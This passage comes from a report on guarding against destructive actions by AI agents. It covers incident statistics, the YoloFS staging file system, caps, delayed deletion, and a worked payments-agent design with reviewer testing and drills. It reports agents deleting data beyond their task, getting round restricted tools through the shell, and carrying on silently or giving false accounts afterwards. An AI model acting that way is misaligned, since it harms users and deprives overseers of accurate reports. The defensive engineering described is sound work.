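Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, the harm was partly or wholly permanent in 40% of cases, took considerable effort to fix in 29% and was easy to fix in 31%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The agents were also unreliable at reporting what had happened. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

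Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision (six reports fall into both groups). These figures can't show how often reviewers prevent damage, because people rarely report a deletion they refused.

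Mistakes by the model played a part in 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness in 218, with some reports involving both. About seven in ten reports came from GitHub, where developers report bugs, so the collection probably misses many silent leaks and most damage to people who don't write software. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label the full set, then checked its work.

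In response they built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It has three parts.

- *Staging.* The agent's changes go to a separate area, and the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
- *Snapshots.* After each command the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state.
- *Permissions by path.* If the agent tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS asks the user about that file. If nobody answers, it refuses.

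YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behaviour. For example, one script deleted the source code after copying it elsewhere, and the agent assumed this was how the program was meant to be released. The real files were still intact in all 11 projects because the changes were waiting for the user's decision.

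On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, while its success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex did just as well without YoloFS, succeeding 100% of the time with 0.4 interruptions per task.

These results are encouraging, but the 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A missing file was easy to spot, whereas a real command may change thousands of files. In the routine tasks, a program approved every request, so these tasks measured how often the user is interrupted but not how well anyone decides. The user's review at the end is still an approval gate, and a user who accepts everything unread loses the protection. However, the review comes only once and shows the actual changes.

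YoloFS runs on Linux, so it wouldn't have worked on the Windows computer in the September case, although staging is what that developer needed. It would have done less for PocketOS, because the deletion there was a message to another company's server, which no local file system can hold back. At most, YoloFS could have prompted the user for permission before the agent read the file containing the token, and by default it doesn't do that for files inside the project.

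### Caps when there is no price

A dollar cap can't limit actions that have no dollar amount, such as deleting customer records or granting access to a folder. For such actions, the cap has to be on a count, such as the number of records deleted, people written to or permissions granted.

The cap can be based on the agent's ordinary workload. If a support agent deletes three customer records on a normal day, a cap of ten in any 24 hours would rarely block legitimate deletions. The bound from the section on caps still applies, so a fault that nobody notices for a 62-hour weekend could lead the agent to delete at most 30 records.

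The cap must count effects rather than requests. The PocketOS deletion was one request, and a single database command can remove a million rows. Counting also makes no sense when some items are worth far more than others. One administrator's password gives access to everything, so the cap should be zero for granting administrator rights, and also for deleting a live database, with a person handling the exceptions.

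A company can sometimes put a rough price on these items by estimating what it would cost to recreate them, such as the cost of editing the Swedish season again. The estimate helps the company decide which actions deserve a review, but it is too uncertain to base an enforced limit on.

### Several routes to the same effect

On a blockchain, every way of spending a token goes through the same contract, so a limit in that contract applies to all of them. An agent on an ordinary computer may have a dozen ways to delete a file. If a rule forbids one command, the agent can do the same thing with another command or a two-line program. In 77 of the 290 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but left the command shell open.

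Railway's customers could delete their data in at least three ways. Deletions through the website were delayed, but those through the API took effect immediately until Railway added a delay there too. The third way is to run a command inside the database, which deletes the data but leaves the volume that stores it in place. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run such a command asked Railway to recover the data, as it had for PocketOS. Railway's staff replied that the two cases were very different, because its safeguards cover deletions of the volume.

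A designer should therefore place the control where the effect happens. Controls on files belong in the file system, controls on records in the database's own permissions, and controls on payments at the bank. If the outside service offers no suitable control, the company can write a small program that holds the only password to the service. The agent must then send its requests through that program, which applies the caps and delays.

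This works only if the agent can't find another password. Before giving an agent access to a machine, somebody should search it for every password and token the agent could read, and work out the worst the agent could do with each one. At PocketOS, that search might have turned up the token that could delete the live database.

### Making the action reversible instead

Nobody outside a bank can make an instant payment reversible, but the company that runs a database, a mail system or a file server can often keep its deletions and messages from being final. There are three common ways to do this.

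*Delayed deletion* hides the data at once and destroys it later. Abdelwahab describes how Railway's software does this for volumes: it delays every deletion by default, calculates when the deletion is due and marks the volume as scheduled. *Draft-then-send* lets the agent write a message or web page that somebody else, or a timer, releases. *Separate backups* are copies that the agent's credentials can't change or delete. Physical equipment sometimes allows a similar delay, as when a plant holds waste water in a tank for a day before releasing it.

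Making an action reversible is usually cheaper than guarding a final one. Suppose storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping a deleted 500-gigabyte volume for two more days then costs $5, interrupts nobody, and lets the owner recover the volume if the deletion turns out within that time to be a mistake. At $60 an hour, the same $5 pays for five minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may well miss the mistake.

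The delay has to be long enough, however, for someone to notice the mistake. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. Crane noticed immediately, but at a company where nobody looks until Monday morning, a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday. A week would be safer for most small companies and would cost $17.50 at the same rate.

The agent must also be unable to end the delay, empty the trash or reach the backups. In all three deletions, the nearest copy was useless. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the volume the agent deleted, the developer's Git history was on the same disk as the files, and Mastiff's backup hadn't worked. Only Railway's copy at another site restored everything. Anyone who relies on a backup should occasionally restore from it, using credentials the agent doesn't have.

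Some deletions should stay final. A customer may have a legal right to have their data erased, and a company that keeps everything for a week has to make sure it erases that data afterwards.

### Disclosure

None of this works for information that has already reached somebody else. About 17% of the incidents and attacks among the 290 reports were leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys. A message can wait for a week as a draft, but once somebody has read it, it is as final as a blockchain transfer, and no bank or token issuer can freeze it.

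Count-based limits also help less when an agent can disclose information. A cap on recipients limits how many people the agent can send a customer list to, but not how much of the list it can send, since one email can contain all of it. A leaked password is the mildest case because replacing it before anyone uses it prevents harm, whereas a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

The control therefore has to come before the agent reads the information, or between reading and sending. An agent that prepares monthly totals can work from invoices with the names removed. An agent that has to read confidential records can lose access to outside channels for the rest of the session, and a person can send what it has written. Both restrictions make the agent less useful. A customer service agent has to write to customers about their own accounts, so it needs a narrow exception, such as permission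 to send a customer's record to the address already on file.

Backups and delayed deletion help when an agent deletes files it shouldn't, but they can make disclosure worse, because every backup is another copy that could leak and delayed deletion keeps sensitive files around longer. An agent's credentials should not allow it to read the backups, even if they already prevent it from deleting them.

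## A worked design for a payments agent, and how to test it

An agent that pays suppliers by instant bank transfer can't use backups or delayed deletion, so its designer has to stop bad payments or keep them small. Suppose a wholesale company runs such an agent. Every figure about the company is an assumption, which a real designer would replace with a figure from their own company's records.

| Assumption | Figure |
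|---|---|
| Working time | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., 250 days a year |
| Payments under $1,000 | 450 a day, averaging $400 |
| Payments from $1,000 to $10,000 | 45 a day, averaging $3,000 |
| Payments above $10,000 | 5 a day, averaging $25,000 |
| New payees | 10 a week, of which 1 in 100 is false |
| Money in the account | $2 million |
| Wrong payments | 1 in 1,000 up to $10,000, and 1 in 200 above it, where fraudsters try harder |
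| Automated reviewer | Catches 89% of wrong payments, refuses 0.4% of correct ones |
| Human reviewer | Catches half of what the automated reviewer misses, costs $60 an hour |

The automated reviewer's rates come from tests on coding commands. The human rate is an optimistic guess, about ten times the rate at which testers in Anthropic's experiment caught the commands that the model missed. The company's reviewers will see far fewer requests and can check each one against a purchase order, but only a test can show whether that is enough.

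### Setting the caps

The 495 payments of up to $10,000 come to $315,000 a day, or $31,500 an hour. Few invoices are due within the hour, so software can spread the payments evenly, and the cap can be set close to the hourly average. A cap of $40,000 in any 60 minutes allows up to $400,000 in a working day, 27% more than the average. A payment that would exceed the cap waits until it fits.

A small program, the gateway, holds the company's only login to the bank and enforces this cap. It also stops paying at 6 p.m. and allows at most $400,000 in any 24 hours. The payment protocol in *AESP* (2026) counts money reserved for unfinished payments towards its rolling totals, and the gateway should do the same.

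Payments above $10,000 don't count towards these caps. Each needs a single-use permission for one payee, one amount and one invoice, and they are limited to $50,000 per payment and $200,000 a day. People make larger payments by hand. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes approvals of this kind, which also expire.

The bank should enforce its own limit, here $600,000 a day, in case the gateway fails. It won't set a low limit by default. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* names supplier payments as one use of the higher limit, which is five times the balance of this company's account. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes thresholds on value and speed that a bank can set for groups of customers. FedNow rejects transfers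 that exceed these thresholds, according to Corporate One, which serves credit unions. The company has to ask its bank to set them.

Customers of European banks have a right to set a limit on instant payments, per day or per transaction, under the instant payments law published on EUR-Lex. But the bank must let the customer change the limit at any time before a payment, so an agent that holds the customer's login could raise its own limit.

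### Choosing which payments wait

The rule for when to ask requires a review to save more than it costs. The automated reviewer lets through 11% of the wrong payments, so a $25,000 payment that reaches a person carries an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.11 × $25,000 = $13.75. A person who catches half of these mistakes saves $6.88 on average, and a five-minute review costs $5. The review isn't worthwhile if the person catches less than 36% of the mistakes.

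By the same calculation, human review of an average smaller payment of $636 saves about 3.5 cents, so people should review these payments only if the automated reviewer has refused them.

New payees get more attention because most of the other controls depend on the list of payees being correct. One employee phones the supplier on a number from the signed contract, and a second confirms the entry. A changed bank account counts as a new payee. In the euro area, banks must also compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. Businesses may opt out of this check when they submit payments in batches, but this company shouldn't opt out.

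The first payment is then held for ten working hours, which is one full working day. Somebody checks the list of held payments at 8 a.m. and 1 p.m., so noticing a false payee takes at most five working hours. Reaching the supplier may take three more hours and cancelling the payment one more. That makes nine hours in total, so the hold is just long enough.

| Task | Times a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
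|---|---|---|---|
| Approve payments above $10,000 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Phone a new payee and confirm the entry | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| Examine payments that the automated reviewer refused | 2.5 | 8 | 20 |
| Check the waiting list | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | | | 81 |

Human review therefore delays about 9.5 of the 500 daily payments, or 1.9%. Checking all 500 for a minute each would take more than eight hours a day and probably catch less. If a false payee costs $2,000 on average, the payee checks save about $9,000 a year, which only covers their cost, but without them the payee list would not protect anything.

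### Halting, restarting and the reserve

On a normal day the automated reviewer refuses about 2.5 payments, including two that are correct. If refusals come at random, three will fall within the same 60 minutes about 17 times a year, but four will do so only a little more than once a year. The gateway therefore halts the agent at the fourth refusal within 60 minutes. If a fault makes every payment wrong, on average only half a wrong payment gets through before the halt. If the reviewer can't detect the fault, this threshold doesn't help, and the hourly cap has to limit the loss.

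Any one of five finance employees can halt the agent. Restarting it takes two of them, and neither may be the person who repaired it. Before restarting it, they compare the gateway's record with the bank's. The cap then stays at $5,000 for the first hour.

The company sets aside $100,000 to cover a bad year. That is enough for one exhausted hourly cap costing $40,000, one large mistake costing up to $50,000, and about $10,000 in missed small payments and false payees. The chance of two large mistakes in the same year is about 5%, and two at the full $50,000 would use up the reserve by themselves.

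| Worst loss | 30-minute response | 14-hour weekday night |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, largest possible payments | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| No controls, an average small payment every ten seconds | $115,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All controls | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| All controls except the 6 p.m. closing time | $40,000 | $85,000 |

With all controls working, a fault that runs overnight loses no more than one that runs for half an hour, because a fault that starts just before 6 p.m. can use up only one hourly cap. The last figure comes from the 24-hour cap. By evening, an average day's payments have used $315,000 of the $400,000, which leaves $85,000 until payments start dropping out of the count at 8 a.m. On a Sunday the whole $400,000 would be available, so the closing time matters most at weekends.

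Responding faster than 30 minutes wouldn't improve the worst case, because four payments of $10,000 exhaust the cap within seconds.

### When one part fails

| What fails | What still holds | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| The approvers' screen shows false details | The list of payees, the phone call and the ceiling on large payments | Up to $200,000 a day, paid to existing suppliers |
| Human reviewers catch 5% instead of 50% | The automated reviewer and all caps | About $7,700 more a year |
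| The automated reviewer catches 10% instead of 89% | The caps and human review of large payments | About $142,000 a year instead of $18,000 |
| A thief steals one administrator's key | The two-person rule for raising limits | None directly, though the thief can halt payments |
| A thief takes over the gateway | The bank's daily limit | Up to $600,000 a day |

The false screen does limited damage because the phone call doesn't depend on it. The company can ask an honest supplier to return a mistaken payment, but it probably won't recover the $200,000 if a thief is already on the payee list.

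The third row deserves more attention than designers might expect. If the automated reviewer gets worse, expected losses rise almost eightfold, whereas a weak human reviewer adds little to them. The halt also becomes much less sensitive, and about 36 wrong payments would get through before the fourth refusal unless the cap stopped them first. The company might not notice the change, because refusals would also fall if the agent improved.

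The gateway is the weakest point, since one machine enforces most of the limits. The bank's limit helps only if a thief who breaks into that machine can't raise it, so the bank should accept an increase only after phoning two directors.

### Planted bad payments

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks, and some of its output contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often very confident. A company therefore can't find out how well its reviewers catch errors by asking them.

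The company can plant wrong payments to test whether reviewers catch them, much as airports insert stored images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures. A tester copies a real payment request and changes one thing, such as the account number, the amount or the invoice it refers to. If somebody approves the planted payment, the gateway discards it. Any substituted account number belongs to the company, in case the gateway fails to do so.

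Human reviewers should receive only plants that the automated reviewer has passed, because the 36% threshold applies to those. One plant a week gives 52 results a year. If reviewers catch half of them, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%, barely enough to show that the review is worth its cost. More plants would give a quicker answer, but people look harder when bad requests are common, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Plants may also look unrealistic, as the artificial threats in the airport programmes sometimes do, so a good score may not carry over to real bad requests.

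The tester can run many more plants, say 200 a month, through a copy of the automated reviewer. At a catch rate of 89%, the margin of error is then about four percentage points either way.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies using AI to review AI measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. On this company's assumptions, that share would be 5.5% for large payments (11% × 50%). The company should measure it directly, because the monitors and the people may find the same payments hard to review.

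### Drills

*Stopping the agent at night.* At 3 a.m. on an unannounced date, the tester reopens the gateway for a few $1 payments to the company's own account and sends an alert. The tester times the response until the bank has refused a payment, not just until somebody answers the phone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides this time into action to flag, flag to human review, and review to mitigation. Recording each part separately shows what to fix. *What to Do in the First 24 Hours After a Protocol Exploit*, a guide from the security company Quantstamp, advises treating every credible alert as real until somebody proves otherwise and moving to a new communication channel, since attackers may be reading the usual one. Staff should practise both. Twelve monthly drills that all finish within 30 minutes are encouraging, but as many as one in five real responses could still take longer.

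*Cancelling a payment.* The tester adds a false payee just after the 1 p.m. check, and staff have to notice it, phone the supplier and cancel the first payment before the ten hours run out. The drill fails if the agent later schedules the same payment again and nobody sees the earlier cancellation.

*Changing the limits.* The tester tries to raise the cap, add a payee and switch off the automated reviewer, first with the agent's credentials and then with a single administrator's. The tester also tries to add a more generous rule alongside the strict one. In *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a new policy can widen the limits even if the old ones stay the same. *AESP* therefore requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. The tester should repeat all these attempts on the bank's website.

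Harty (2021) reports in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* that a scheduling fault made the bank issue about 75,000 duplicate payments worth £130 million. To test whether the agent would duplicate payments when restarting a half-finished batch, the tester has it send 40 small payments to the company's own accounts and cuts it off when the bank has accepted 20 but the agent has recorded only 18. After the restart, the bank's statement should show 40 payments and no duplicates.

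The test should also run over a weekend, because a bank may recognise repeated requests only for a limited time. Lead Bank, for example, does so for 48 hours. Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 8 a.m. is 62 hours, so a batch that passes the test on a Tuesday could still be paid twice if it is retried after a weekend. The gateway therefore needs its own permanent record of paid invoices.

### Measures, and when to reduce the agent's authority

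The company should decide what each bad result will lead to before it runs the test, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The automated reviewer catches fewer than 80% of plants | People also approve payments from $1,000 to $10,000, another 45 a day |
| Human reviewers catch fewer than 36% of their plants | People make payments above $10,000 themselves |
| A stop drill takes an hour or longer | Halve the hourly cap, because the worst loss has doubled |
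| Staff miss the deadline in a cancellation drill | Double the hold on new payees |
| The agent or one person manages to raise a limit | Halt the agent until somebody has closed the route |
| A restart pays any invoice twice | Halt the agent until it passes the test |

Halving the cap to $20,000 limits the agent to $200,000 a day, so staff would have to pay the rest by hand. That gives the company a reason to fix its response time quickly. Restoring the agent's authority requires two people and a repeat of the test.

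The company should also track how many payments wait for review, how long they wait and how often people release a held payment early. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. So a new model could match the old one's accuracy and still overload the reviewers.

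### What published rules require

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it, override it and halt it in a safe state through a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and an agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act.

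A company could still use Article 14 as a checklist, but the article sets no catch rate or response time. It refers to people being able to "reverse" the system's output, which is impossible once an instant payment has settled. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In this example the company, not the model's provider, decides how many requests each reviewer sees.

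Singapore's guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is more specific. It lists payments among the irreversible actions for which companies should define human checkpoints, and it recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisors can't be reached. The framework also says that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and one of its examples requires approval only for payments above a set amount, although a literal reading of the checkpoint recommendation would send all 500 daily payments to a person.

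Its payroll case meets the requirement in another way. Before each monthly run, a human resources director at the company Terminal 3 signs a permission that includes a cap on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside that permission, and the agent never sees salaries or account numbers. The supplier agent's caps are also a form of advance approval, but a weaker one, because nobody knows the day's exact total beforehand.

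IMDA suggests auditing reviewers by how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, with a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. The rejection rate would be almost useless at this company, because fewer than one wrong payment among the 1,250 large ones its agent proposes each year would get past the automated reviewer. An excellent human reviewer and a careless one would both approve nearly everything, so the company could tell them apart only by planting wrong payments.

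Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, advises customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to require stricter approval, from one or more reviewers, for operations such as financial transactions. It also says that fixed rules should ultimately determine which requests go to a person. The supplier agent follows this advice, because amounts and the list of payees determine which payments wait, and the automated reviewer can only hold additional ones. AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations if they are narrow and revocable, but says that the riskiest operations should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. It leaves customers to decide whether a $400 payment to a known supplier is among the riskiest.

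A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends automating the first review and monitoring how many requests are waiting. Both pages recommend showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. Because that reasoning may repeat the agent's mistake, the purchase order and the supplier's record should come first on the screen. AWS also recommends checking approval records for signs of reviewer fatigue, but it doesn't suggest planting bad requests to test reviewers.
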